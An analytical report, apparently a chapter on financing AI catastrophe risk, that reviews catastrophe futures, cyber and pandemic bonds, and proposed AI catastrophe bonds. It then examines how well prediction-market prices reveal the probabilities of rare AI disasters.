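A firm willing to keep the risk would have to deposit $285 million to sell $300 million of protection at 5 cents. In a year without a blackout, it would earn the same 5.3% as the sellers in the Houston example, plus any interest on the deposit. The exchange ForecastEx passes on what it earns from investing traders' collateral, and its affiliate Interactive Brokers was paying customers 3.83% a year in June 2025. A total return of about 9% might attract some investors, though they could lose the whole deposit at once.

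### Chicago's catastrophe contracts

In December 1992, four months after Hurricane Andrew devastated southern Florida, the Chicago Board of Trade introduced futures on insurance losses. The exchange hoped that insurers would buy them as an alternative to reinsurance and that investors would sell them.

Each contract was worth $25,000 multiplied by a ratio. The ratio was losses from storms, earthquakes and similar events in one quarter divided by the premiums insurers had collected, based on reports from a sample of companies. If traders expected losses of 10% of premiums, the futures would trade at about $2,500. If a hurricane then raised the ratio to 50%, they would settle at $12,500, and someone who had bought at $2,500 would gain $10,000 per contract. The exchange capped the ratio at 2, which limited the sellers' losses.

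The settlement source was too slow. Insurers had only until the end of the following quarter to report their losses, and traders saw just one interim figure before the final one. Claims from the January 1994 earthquake in Northridge, near Los Angeles, kept arriving for months, and the contract settled too low. An insurer that correctly predicted a disaster could therefore still receive too little.

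In 1995 the exchange switched to options based on PCS's estimates of industry losses. It offered separate contracts for the whole country, several regions, and Florida, Texas and California. Each $100 million of industry losses counted as one point, worth $200. Most traders combined two options into a "spread" that worked like a layer of reinsurance. For example, one spread paid nothing if losses were below $4 billion (40 points) and a maximum of $4,000 if they reached $6 billion (60 points). An insurer that wanted $100 million of protection would have needed 25,000 of these spreads. Trading was always thin, and the exchange delisted the options in 2000.

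The usual explanation is basis risk, the risk that an insurer's losses will differ from those of the whole industry. The evidence is mixed. The economists Scott Harrington and Greg Niehaus found in 1999 that contracts for individual states would have been an effective hedge for many insurers. In a 2004 study, Cummins, Lalonde and Phillips simulated hurricane losses in Florida and found that a statewide index worked well mainly for the largest insurers. Smaller insurers often had customers concentrated in one part of the state, so they would have needed contracts for smaller areas.

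The timing was also unlucky, because new reinsurers had set up in Bermuda after Hurricane Andrew and the price of reinsurance fell for most of the late 1990s. Insurers could buy custom cover from companies they already knew, and regulators gave them credit for it, so they had little reason to try something unfamiliar. Investors saw few buyers and did not bother to learn the market. The lack of trading then discouraged other insurers.

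However, catastrophe bonds date from the same period, and many used the same PCS estimates, so an industry-wide trigger was probably not the fatal flaw. Large buyers seem to have preferred negotiating one big deal with a group of investors rather than buying protection through thousands of small trades.

Contract D would face some of the same difficulties, and nobody yet publishes a trusted estimate of AI losses as PCS does for hurricanes. One advantage is that a company that needs a lot of AI cover today may be unable to buy it elsewhere, whereas insurers in the 1990s could buy cheap reinsurance instead.

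### Weather contracts that businesses use

Other weather contracts have done better. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange has listed contracts on temperature since 1999, and energy companies use them to offset lost sales in mild winters. Beylin notes that the exchange designed them after asking utilities at what temperature people turn on their heating or air conditioning. The exchange also lists them regularly, so a utility can work out a hedging strategy once and reuse it. He argues that businesses are very unlikely to do this for contracts that may appear only once. An exchange that wanted hedgers to use C would therefore do better listing it every quarter, for every region.

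ForecastEx began offering hurricane contracts in 2025. Brown, who works for Interactive Brokers, expects companies that want protection to push prices above the true odds, which would attract sellers. If the price rose to 20 cents and the real chance was 10%, someone who bet against the hurricane would pay 80 cents for a contract worth 90 cents on average. The argument is sound, but Brown acknowledges that the market still needs many more participants.

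Insurance Journal says farmers and organizers of outdoor events reportedly use event contracts against bad weather, and shipping companies use them against rising fuel prices. It names no companies and gives no amounts, so this is fairly weak evidence that large businesses can rely on them. Robert Hunter, a former Texas insurance commissioner, suggests a more realistic use, in which a Florida homeowner whose insurance doesn't cover the first $10,000 of damage could buy hurricane contracts to cover that amount.

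In the order book for contract C, a restaurant that would lose $10,000 of food in a blackout could buy 10,000 contracts at 5 cents each for $500. Even a thin market could handle purchases of that size, so AI event contracts might be useful to small businesses long before they could protect a developer.

### Whether speculators are enough

Speculators who disagree about the odds can trade with each other, but they have a reason to be cautious. If someone who trades only for profit offers to sell you contract D at 5 cents, they may know something you don't. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 that, under idealized assumptions, perfectly rational traders would refuse every such offer. A hedger solves this problem by having a reason to trade other than profit. An insurer, for example, may willingly pay 5 cents for a contract worth 3 cents if the contract protects it from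 a ruinous loss.

Sports markets work without hedgers because fans enjoy betting and will accept losing a little on average. AI enthusiasts might trade contract A for the same reason, especially since each new model would give them something to disagree about. Few people seem likely to trade contract D for fun.

Beylin argues that an exchange shouldn't list a contract unless it has documented interest from potential hedgers. This rule would prevent a lot of gambling, but it would probably also rule out A, whose price might be useful to governments and researchers who never trade it. If too few people traded A or D, a government or foundation could pay a trading firm to keep quoting prices. Guaranteeing that anyone could buy or sell 50,000 contracts might be enough to produce a public estimate.

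## Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

A developer could use a catastrophe bond to buy hundreds of millions of dollars of protection in one deal instead of looking for thousands of small sellers on an exchange. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have issued one. Investors have bought bonds covering cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, so they might well accept an AI bond if it paid enough. But the sums under discussion are tiny compared with the damage a serious AI disaster could do.

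### A coupon that depends on safety

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil set out the main proposal in AI Frontiers in January 2026. A developer would sponsor a bond with one or more of the triggers already discussed, and hedge funds and specialized catastrophe bond funds would buy it.

Each developer's coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on the developer's safety practices. A "Catastrophic Risk Index" would score those practices, much as a credit rating scores a borrower. An industry consortium or standards body would compile the index, drawing on the work of testing organizations such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish data about their risks and allow outside audits.

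Suppose two developers each sponsor a $100 million bond, and the safer one pays 10% a year while the riskier one pays 14%. The difference is $4 million a year, which is a weak incentive for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. The difference would matter more if regulators required much larger bonds as a condition of a license, which AI Frontiers suggests they could do. On a $5 billion bond, the same gap in rates would cost the riskier developer $200 million a year.

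Reti has a commercial interest in the idea. His AI Frontiers biography lists him as co-founder and CEO of Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk, and an index like this would create demand for such work. The index is probably further from being ready than the proposal suggests. Organizations can already test whether a model has dangerous abilities, but investors need to know the chance of a payout. Nobody has a reliable way to turn a test score into an annual probability of disaster, such as 1% or 3%.

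### How much cover $50 million a year would buy

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2%, which means that investors would lose an average of $2 a year for every $100 they put in. To find the coupon, it multiplies this by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 and then adds the expected loss again:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

It then supposes that five developers each pay $10 million a year. Their combined $50 million would support about $357 million of cover at a 14% coupon, or $500 million at 10%.

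This formula counts the expected loss twice. The catastrophe bond market defines the multiple as the whole spread (what investors earn on top of the interest on the collateral) divided by the expected loss. *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*, an article in the catastrophe bond trade publication Artemis, uses the multiple this way. By this definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 gives a coupon of 8% to 12%, and $50 million a year would buy between $417 million and $625 million of cover.

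The mistake is small compared with the uncertainty about the expected loss. In the table, the multiple stays at 4 to 6 and only the expected loss varies.

| Expected loss per year | Coupon, market definition | Cover for $50 million a year | Coupon, AI Frontiers formula | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2–3% | $1.7–2.5 billion | 2.5–3.5% | $1.4–2.0 billion |
| 2% | 8–12% | $417–625 million | 10–14% | $357–500 million |
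| 5% | 20–30% | $167–250 million | 25–35% | $143–200 million |

Investors usually want a higher multiple for a more remote risk, because they expect a minimum return for tying up their money. A bond with an expected loss of 0.5% would therefore probably pay more than 3%.

Investors could also misjudge the risk for a long time without finding out. Suppose they accept a 10% coupon because they think the annual chance of losing everything is 2%, when it is really 5%. A three-year bond would still have an 86% chance of ending without a loss.

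The proposal also leaves open whether the five developers would share the money. Separate bonds would give each developer only $70 million to $100 million of cover, but a disaster at any one of them could empty a shared pool. Five developers with independent 2% annual risks would trigger a shared pool in almost 10% of years, so investors would demand far more than a 14% coupon.

Either way, the cover is small. Even $500 million is only a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) considers a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damages, and $500 million would cover 0.5% of that. AI Frontiers describes its estimate as a minimum and thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Developers could afford to pay more than $10 million each, since Anthropic takes in $10 million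 of revenue in less than three hours. But covering a single $20 billion liability at a 10% to 14% coupon would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year.

### What investors charge for cyber risk

Bonds that cover cyberattacks are the closest existing comparison. Like AI risk, cyber risk changes quickly, and a single flaw can harm thousands of companies at once. Cyber bonds sold under Rule 144A grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion a year later, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. That is less than 2% of the catastrophe bond market, which Artemis put at $67.6 billion in late November 2026.

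The insurer Beazley sponsored the largest cyber bond, worth $300 million, in December 2025. It pays out when Beazley's own losses from a cyber event pass a threshold. The bond is divided into three slices, or tranches. The figures below come from Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), and the multiples are calculated from them.

| Tranche | Losses it helps cover | Size | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
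|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | $140 million | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Class B | $600 million to $1 billion | $100 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Class C | $500 million to $600 million | $60 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Beazley pays investors about $25 million a year for this protection, nearly seven times the $3.7 million it should expect to get back in an average year.

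Class C has almost the same expected loss as the proposed AI bond, and its 10.5% spread is near the bottom of the range in AI Frontiers. But Beazley was a repeat sponsor with an established cyber insurance business, and a specialist firm had modeled the risk. A developer's first bond would have neither advantage, so it might be priced more like Beazley's 2024 bonds, some of which paid 10.5 to 11.3 times the expected loss. At those multiples, an AI bond with a 2% expected loss would pay 21% to 23%, and $50 million a year would buy only about $220 million to $240 million of cover.

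AI Frontiers suggests that investors could short technology stocks to protect themselves against a simultaneous crash in AI shares, but this could get expensive. An investor with $10 million of AI catastrophe bonds might earn $1 million a year, and would lose all of that on a $10 million short position if technology shares rose by 10%.

The price of an AI bond might fall as investors got used to it. Executives at Gallagher Securities say the "innovation premium" on cyber bonds has disappeared, though their firm arranged Beazley's bond and has an interest in attracting more sponsors. But the rating agency AM Best notes that cyber multiples are still well above the 2025 average of 2.97 for property bonds, and thinks they may have fallen partly because Beazley and Chubb were open with investors about their cyber portfolios (Artemis). If so, a developer that published good safety data might get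 cheaper cover even without a formal index.

No cyber catastrophe bond is publicly known to have paid out. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, but an investment manager quoted by Artemis thought it unlikely to trigger the bonds and saw no significant change in their prices. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud service may have cost billions of dollars. Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) reports that the outage was too mild to count as a catastrophe under the kind of cover Hannover Re buys through its Cumulus Re bond. Investors have therefore collected high coupons through two very large disruptions. The bonds are meant for worse events, so this doesn't prove they are badly designed, but their triggers remain largely untested.

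Some investors may already be covering AI disasters without having priced in the risk. If criminals used AI to run a huge ransomware attack and Beazley's policies covered the damage, the losses could trigger its bond. Investors also seem willing to cover deliberate attacks. Artemis reported that in 2026 AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of protection through the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States. The bond also covers storms.

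### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank issued $320 million of bonds to help poor countries respond to pandemics, and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) quotes a critic who said investors wanted twice as many bonds as were available. Investors also accepted a low return for a new kind of risk. Artemis put the safer class's expected loss at 3.57% and reported (2017) that it paid 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, which is less than twice the expected loss.

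The bonds failed their first serious test, an Ebola outbreak that had killed about 1,700 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo by July 2019. They would have paid $45 million after 250 deaths, but they also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Only a few people had died in neighboring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. A separate World Bank cash fund did send money.

For COVID-19, the conditions included 250 deaths, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak. Cases in the covered countries also had to be growing exponentially. The 12 weeks ended on March 23, 2020, but the first calculation showed that growth was not yet exponential, according to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*. A second calculation in mid-April showed that growth had been exponential since March 31. The World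 Bank allocated the money on April 27, almost four months after China reported the outbreak, and finished transferring it by the end of September, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

Investors in the riskier class lost all their principal. The safer class could lose at most 16.67% of its principal to a coronavirus pandemic. The total payout, including the matching swaps, was $195.84 million for 64 countries.

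Before this payout, Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, called the scheme "a good deal for investors, not for global health." She was right about the design, but the payout was nearly twice the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums. Artemis also defends the timing, because the poorest countries had less than 1% of the world's reported cases when the trigger was met. This is only partly convincing, since those countries could have used the money to prepare before cases arrived, and delay can make an outbreak response much more expensive. Tacheva and colleagues cite estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month and $490 million about four months later. The World Bank shelved a planned second sale in 2020.

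An AI bond could easily repeat these mistakes. Investors might like a rule that an AI attack must cause damage in two countries, because it would filter out smaller incidents, but a city whose power grid had failed would get nothing if the damage stayed in one country. A 12-week wait would be even worse for an attack that spread through computer networks in hours. Strong demand from investors is therefore poor evidence that a bond will help victims, since it may only mean that the trigger is hard to meet.

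### Who should write the trigger

Leung and colleagues argue that no catastrophe bonds exist for failures at a major AI provider because nobody has agreed on a measurable trigger. A provider might withdraw a faulty model without causing large insured losses, or cause large losses while its service stays online. They expect catastrophe bonds to arrive fifth among six ways to handle this risk, after captives and reinsurance pools but before a government program.

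Existing cyber bonds show two ways around the problem. An outage is easy to measure, so a bond modeled on Cumulus Re could pay out if a leading AI service were unavailable for several days, although it would not cover most of the disasters people fear. Alternatively, an insurer could sponsor a bond that pays out based on the insurer's own AI claims. Most of the 2023 and 2024 cyber deals listed by the Geneva Association have triggers based on the sponsor's own losses. Such a trigger would be harder for a developer to use, because its largest losses might be court awards that arrive years later.

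A separate academic proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would leave the choice to each developer. These bonds would cover failures of present-day AI systems, such as a chatbot that confidently gives false information where accuracy matters. The developer would define the bad outcome before the sale, and auditors would rate the definition and the company's safety procedures. If the outcome occurred, the principal would go to victims. To keep auditors independent, a neutral body could assign them in rotation and bar them from consulting for the companies they rate.

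The case for these bonds rests on a simple model. Suppose that *p* is the chance that investors lose everything, *r* is what a dollar becomes in a safe investment, and *R* is what it becomes in the AI bond if nothing goes wrong. An investor who cares only about the average return needs

*R* = *r* / (1 − *p*).

If the safe investment pays 4% and *p* is 2%, the AI bond must pay about 6.1%. The investor in the model also dislikes risk and therefore wants a higher return than this. A developer can make the bond cheaper by making its system safer on average, which reduces *p*. It can also do so by explaining the system better, which reduces investors' estimate of *p* if they expect the system's typical effects to be well above the trigger.

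A developer can also reduce *p* by choosing a trigger that is almost impossible to meet. A bond that pays only if a medical chatbot kills 100 people is safer for investors than one that pays after a single death, so it will have a lower yield. Investors might demand a higher yield if the trigger is vague, but they have no reason to do so because it is narrow. Someone who represents the victims would have to set a minimum standard for the trigger, and for bonds that regulators require, that should probably be the regulator.

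### Collateral, audits and shared losses

Full collateral makes a bond expensive because the money can back only that bond, while an insurer can back many unrelated policies with the same dollar. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. A developer with plenty of cash could instead put $100 million of its own in a trust for victims. It would save $10 million or more a year in coupon payments but lose the $100 million after a disaster.

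Insurers gain much less from pooling when the same AI failure could hit all their customers at once. An insurer facing thousands of simultaneous claims may also be unable to pay them all, whereas the money behind a catastrophe bond is already set aside. A catastrophe bond therefore makes the most sense for developers that could not set aside the cash themselves and for risks that insurers cannot spread.

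Trout and colleagues also argue that catastrophe bonds cannot replace safety standards, audits and underwriting, because developers know much more about their systems than investors do. Somebody still has to estimate the risk, which is expensive, before a bond can be sold. The argument is sound, though Trout's employer sells a competing product. It is also compatible with the AI Frontiers proposal, whose index depends on audits. Weil co-wrote both works. The proposed bond would give investors a reason to read the audits and developers a modest reason to do well in them.

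The incentive would weaken if the whole industry's losses triggered the bonds. Suppose a careless developer caused most of $10 billion in losses and all five developers' bonds paid out. Investors in the careful developers' bonds would lose money because of a rival's mistake, so they would charge those developers for that risk in advance. AI Frontiers replies that the index could still give careful developers a lower coupon. That helps only if the index measures how careful each developer is, and an industry-wide trigger was supposed to make that measurement less important.

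Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could instead insure one another through a jointly owned mutual, as nuclear power companies do. Members would have a strong reason to inspect each other because they would share the cost of any member's losses. The mutual could then sponsor a catastrophe bond for losses too large for it to cover.

### What a failed sale would mean

AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy AI bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk of catastrophe "may be higher than developers or regulators have assumed".

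When investors demand a higher coupon than an AI developer offers, the price alone doesn't show why. Suppose a developer offers 10% and investors demand 20%. They may believe the expected loss is 4% and want the usual five times that amount. Or they may agree with the developer's estimate of 2% but want ten times the expected loss because they have never seen such a contract, don't understand the trigger or already own too many AI shares.

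Cyber catastrophe bond prices can change substantially for reasons other than the estimated risk. Between Beazley's 2024 bonds and its December 2025 bond, the average spread fell by more than a quarter, from 12.25% to 8.83%, even though the average expected loss rose from 1.15% to 1.39% (Artemis). Someone using the spread alone to measure cyber risk would have concluded that the risk had fallen.

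A lack of bond sales can also be a misleading sign of investor demand. By September 2026 nobody had issued a Rule 144A cyber bond that year. Brittany Baker of the risk-modeling firm CyberCube explained in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) that investors wanted more bonds than sponsors were offering, because insurers could buy ordinary reinsurance cheaply. AI developers have fewer cheap alternatives, so sponsors for AI bonds might be easier to find. But Tomei, Jain and Franklin suggest in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that it may take a very large AI incident to create a market for these bonds.

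A failed sale would be better evidence of danger if several developers offered bonds with the same trigger, size and maturity. If investors bought four of the bonds at 12% but refused the fifth at 20%, unfamiliarity with AI bonds could not explain the difference. They would probably have doubts about the fifth developer, although the reason might be that it disclosed too little, not that it seemed unsafe.

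## What the price would say about the probability

If a contract that pays $1 after an AI disaster traded at 5 cents, the true chance of disaster might be 2% rather than 5%, because investors pay extra for money that arrives when their other investments have collapsed. It might be 1% if sellers earn no interest on the money they deposit. Prices for frequent events, such as inflation reports, have been quite accurate, but that is weak evidence that prices would be accurate for an event that might happen once a century. The sections below assume that the clearing house always pays the winners, although a large enough disaster could prevent payment.

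### When a dollar is worth more after the disaster

Suppose that contract C, on an AI-driven attack on the power grid, has a true probability of *p*. An extra dollar is worth *m* times as much to a trader if the attack happens as it is otherwise. The trader buys one contract for *q* dollars. If the attack happens, the trader gains 1 − *q* dollars, each worth *m*. If it doesn't, the trader loses *q* ordinary dollars. The trade is just worth making when the two sides balance:

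*pm*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*.

Solving for *q* gives the formula used earlier for sellers' asking prices:

*q* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Economists call *q* the risk-neutral probability, because it would equal the true probability if traders valued a dollar equally in both cases. If *p* is 2% and *m* is 3, *q* is 0.06 / 1.04, or about 5.8 cents. Someone who read this price as the true probability would overestimate it almost threefold, even if every trader knew *p*.

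An *m* of 3 is roughly right for the fund in the earlier example, whose wealth falls by 30% in the disaster. For contract A, on METR's time-horizon report, *m* might be below 1. If AI shares rose and traders' wealth grew by 10%, *m* would be about 0.75 under the same model of risk aversion.

| True probability | Price if *m* = 0.75 | Price if *m* = 1 | Price if *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 cents | 2 cents | 5.8 cents |
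| 20% | 15.8 cents | 20 cents | 42.9 cents |
| 50% | 42.9 cents | 50 cents | 75 cents |

An observer would have to know *m* to recover the probability from the price, and nobody can measure *m* directly. A price of 5.8 cents implies a 3.9% chance if *m* is 1.5 and a 1.2% chance if *m* is 5.

The value of *m* also depends on who is trading. Someone who stakes $50 for fun and owns no shares has an *m* close to 1, while a utility that would lose millions in a blackout has a much higher one. If hedgers push the price of a 10% hurricane risk up to 15 cents, as in an example from Insurance Journal, *m* is about 1.6. Attracting more hedgers makes a market more useful for transferring risk but makes its price a less reliable estimate of the probability.

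Demand for protection may have skewed the probabilities implied by interest-rate options. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compares Kalshi's prices for late 2025 with those of options that large institutions trade. The options implied that the Fed would most likely leave interest rates alone, while Kalshi's prices and a survey of professionals leaned toward a cut. The institutions may have been paying extra to protect their bonds against rates staying high. But the options also track a slightly different interest rate, which could explain part of the gap.

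### The cost of locked-up money

Now suppose that *m* is 1 and everyone agrees that an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year. Savings accounts pay 4%, and the exchange pays nothing on deposits. A seller who deposits 1 − *q* dollars has a 99% chance of getting $1 back, so to do as well as a saver the seller needs

0.99 = 1.04 × (1 − *q*),

which gives a price of about 4.8 cents. A buyer has a 1% chance of receiving $1 in a year, and will therefore pay at most 0.01 / 1.04, or just under 1 cent. They cannot agree on a price, even though they agree completely about the risk.

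The buyer and seller would together have to leave $1 on the exchange for a year, giving up 4 cents of interest. To make up for that, the buyer's estimate of the probability in this example must be at least 4 percentage points higher than the seller's. A skeptic who believes 1% could sell to a pessimist who believes 5%, at 4.8 cents. But if everyone's estimate were between 0% and 3%, nobody would trade, and an observer could not tell whether traders thought the event was nearly impossible or fairly worrying.

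The problem is worse for longer contracts. Contract E, on the deaths of a tenth of humanity, runs for five years. A seller who put the chance at 1% over the whole period would need about 18.6 cents, while a buyer with the same belief would pay only 0.8 cents.

Paying interest on both sides' positions solves most of this. If the exchange paid the full 4%, buyer and seller would both accept a price of 1 cent. The main exchanges differ:

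- Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to customers with an average monthly balance of at least $250. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, the announcement that introduced these payments, gave a rate of 4.05%.
- ForecastEx paid 3.13% on the market value of positions in August 2026, according to Interactive Brokers. The economist Torres, who works there, notes that holders of "yes" and "no" both receive it.
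- Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected markets. Its list in March 2026 had 13 of them, all on elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none on AI.

At Kalshi's rate, the seller in the one-year example would need about 1.5 cents and the buyer would pay about 1 cent, so a small disagreement would be enough for a trade. But all three exchanges can change their rates at any time, so someone selling a five-year contract cannot be sure of the return. Fees can also matter a lot for unlikely events. Interactive Brokers charges 1 cent per contract, which is as much as the buyer of a contract on an event with a 1% chance can expect to collect.

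Some evidence suggests that locked-up money has distorted real prices. A 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that prices on the now-closed exchange InTrade were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones when the outcome was a long way off. The distortion disappeared as the contracts approached settlement, as we would expect if lost interest caused it.

### Traders who disagree

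People have very different opinions about AI risk. Suppose nine-tenths of the money in the market for contract C belongs to people who think the chance is 0.1%, and the other tenth to people who think it is 20%. The average belief, weighted by money, is about 2.1%. How close the price is to 2.1 cents depends on how boldly people bet.

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumes that traders don't mind risk and each stake their whole budget on whichever side looks profitable. At a price of 10 cents, a dollar buys ten "yes" contracts but only 1.1 "no" contracts. Since every "yes" needs a matching "no", nine times as much money must be on the "no" side. The money in the example divides this way, so the price would be 10 cents, nearly five times the average belief.

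In Manski's model, the price equals the share of money held by people who think the event is likelier than the price implies. It shows very little about *how much* likelier they think it is. If the price is *B*, the average belief could be anywhere between *B*² and 2*B* − *B*², which is 1% to 19% for a price of 10 cents. At the lower end, nine-tenths of traders think the event is impossible and the rest think its chance is just above 10%. At the upper end, nine-tenths think the chance is just below 10% and the rest are certain it will happen.

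An early draft of Manski's paper prompted a reply from Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. They argue that real people rarely bet everything they have. In their main model, traders are moderately averse to risk (they maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth), and someone with wealth *y* who believes the chance is *b* buys

*y*(*b* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

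contracts, or sells if the number is negative. A person who disagrees twice as much with the price therefore trades twice as much. When purchases and sales balance, the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Contract C would trade at 2.1 cents.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also modeled traders with other attitudes to risk. When traders' beliefs spanned 10 percentage points, the price was usually within one percentage point of the average belief. They call Manski's assumptions a worst case. They tested their theory on a contest in which about 1,300 people estimated the chance of victory in each professional football game, and found that the average estimates were close to the prices on a real-money exchange.

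Wolfers and Zitzewitz are probably right about elections and football, where most prices are in the middle of the range. Their defense is weaker for an AI disaster. They warn that prices are less reliable near $0 or $1 and when beliefs are widely dispersed, and a contract like C would have both problems. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at 50 cents, but at 2 cents it could mean the average belief is 1% or 3%. Their model also leaves out hedging, which is the main reason a utility would buy C. In the final version of his paper, Manski accepts that his result depends on how traders behave, and concludes that prices depend jointly on people's beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk.

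Even a perfect measure of traders' average belief would be only as accurate as the beliefs themselves. Football fans can learn from thousands of past games, but there have been too few AI-driven blackouts for anyone to know whether 0.1% or 20% is closer to the true probability.

### Accuracy on economic news

The best evidence for trusting regulated markets comes from the Federal Reserve study. Diercks and colleagues collected individual trades from Kalshi's markets on inflation, unemployment and interest rates. Each market has contracts with different thresholds, so the difference in price between two neighboring contracts gives the probability that the result will fall between their thresholds. In July 2025, for example, a contract that paid out if the Fed's main interest rate was above 4% after its December meeting cost 40 cents, and the contract for a rate above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The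 difference implied an 18% chance that the rate would be between the two.

They then compared forecasts from these prices since 2022 with standard benchmarks, which were Bloomberg's survey of economists for inflation and unemployment and the futures market for the Fed's rate. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on the day of the announcement.

| Announcement | Benchmark's error | Error of Kalshi's median forecast |
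|---|---|---|
| Overall consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Inflation excluding food and energy | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Fed's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi did better on overall inflation, though the difference is only weakly significant. The differences on the second measure of inflation and on unemployment could easily be due to chance. Kalshi had a perfect record on interest rates, but its advantage there comes from a single meeting in September 2024, when the Fed surprised many people by cutting rates by half a point. Kalshi's traders had narrowly favored that outcome. About five months before a meeting, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of professional forecasters.

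A market can forecast the most likely outcome well and still give bad probabilities, so the study also tested calibration. If the probabilities are right, results should fall in the lowest tenth of the market's forecast distribution about a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other tenth. Kalshi's forecasts came fairly close to this, both on the day and 28 days ahead. The main exception was that low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than the forecasts implied. Traders had therefore paid slightly too much for protection against high inflation and unemployment, as they would if *m* were above 1 for those outcomes.

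The study is least reassuring about extreme outcomes. Few people trade the contracts with the highest and lowest thresholds, so the latest price may be days old. For most of the period studied in 2025, Kalshi's prices implied much higher chances of inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy than surveys of forecasters did. The researchers cannot tell whether risk premiums or the kind of people who use Kalshi caused the gap.

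Economic statistics may also be an unusually easy subject. In *Comment on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, the economist Rothschild (2026) reports that a simple rating formula based on past results did about as well as Polymarket's prices on professional baseball, football and hockey. He expects markets to add more on politics and technological milestones, where useful information is scattered among many people. That is encouraging for contract A, since researchers at several companies each know something about how fast models are improving, but he does not test that expectation.

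### Cheap contracts lose money

An AI disaster contract would probably cost less than 10 cents, and contracts in that range have been poor guides to probability. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025, using each contract's final price and, where possible, its daily prices over the previous ten days. On average, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

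This pattern is called favorite-longshot bias, and horse-race bettors have shown it for decades. The errors are small in percentage points but large relative to the price. If contracts costing 5 cents win 3% of the time, the price is only 2 percentage points too high, but buyers lose 40% of what they spend. The bias was present even in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts.

Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the losses by assuming that traders' average belief was about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. For an event with a 30% chance, the average belief would be about 32%, a minor error. But it would be 5.4% for an event with a 1% chance, and 4.6% for one with a 0.1% chance. They fitted their model to broad price ranges, so it may not hold for events this rare. If it did, the price would be nearly the same for a risk of one in a hundred as for one in a thousand.

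Other data suggest a milder bias. *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, by an analyst writing as jonbecker, examined 72.1 million Kalshi trades and found that contracts bought at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, a loss of about 16%. Counting trades gives more weight to popular markets than counting contracts does, which may explain much of the difference. Even in these data, people who bought "yes" at 1 cent lost 41% on average, so the true chance was closer to 0.6%.

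The bias may also be shrinking. By one of Bürgi and colleagues' measures, it was less than half as strong in early 2025 as in 2024, and Whelan's *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* predicts that it will keep shrinking. But some of it may be permanent. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that an exchange's fees can produce a version of the same pattern.

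An observer could correct for a known bias by reading a price of 5 cents as a probability of 3% or 4%. But the correction would come from contracts on events like tomorrow's temperature or the next Oscar winner, and people might misjudge the probability of an AI attack by much more, or in the other direction.

### How long it would take to check a 1% price

Bürgi and colleagues could measure the bias in cheap contracts because they had more than 100,000 prices at or below 10 cents, but a market on a single kind of AI disaster would produce only one result a year.

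Suppose that contract C trades at 1 cent every year and the attack never happens. Ten years without an attack would be only weak evidence that the price was right, because even if the true risk were 5% a year, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no attack in that time. It would take 59 years without an attack to rule out a 5% risk with the usual 95% confidence, and 99 years to rule out a 3% risk. Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk, with about a 5% chance of error either way, would take roughly 1,500 years. AI systems would change enormously long before then, and the risk would change with them.

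One attack in the third year would also be weak evidence about whether the market's price was accurate. It would be surprising if the annual risk were 1%, but events that unlikely happen often somewhere in the world, and a defender of the market could reasonably call it bad luck.

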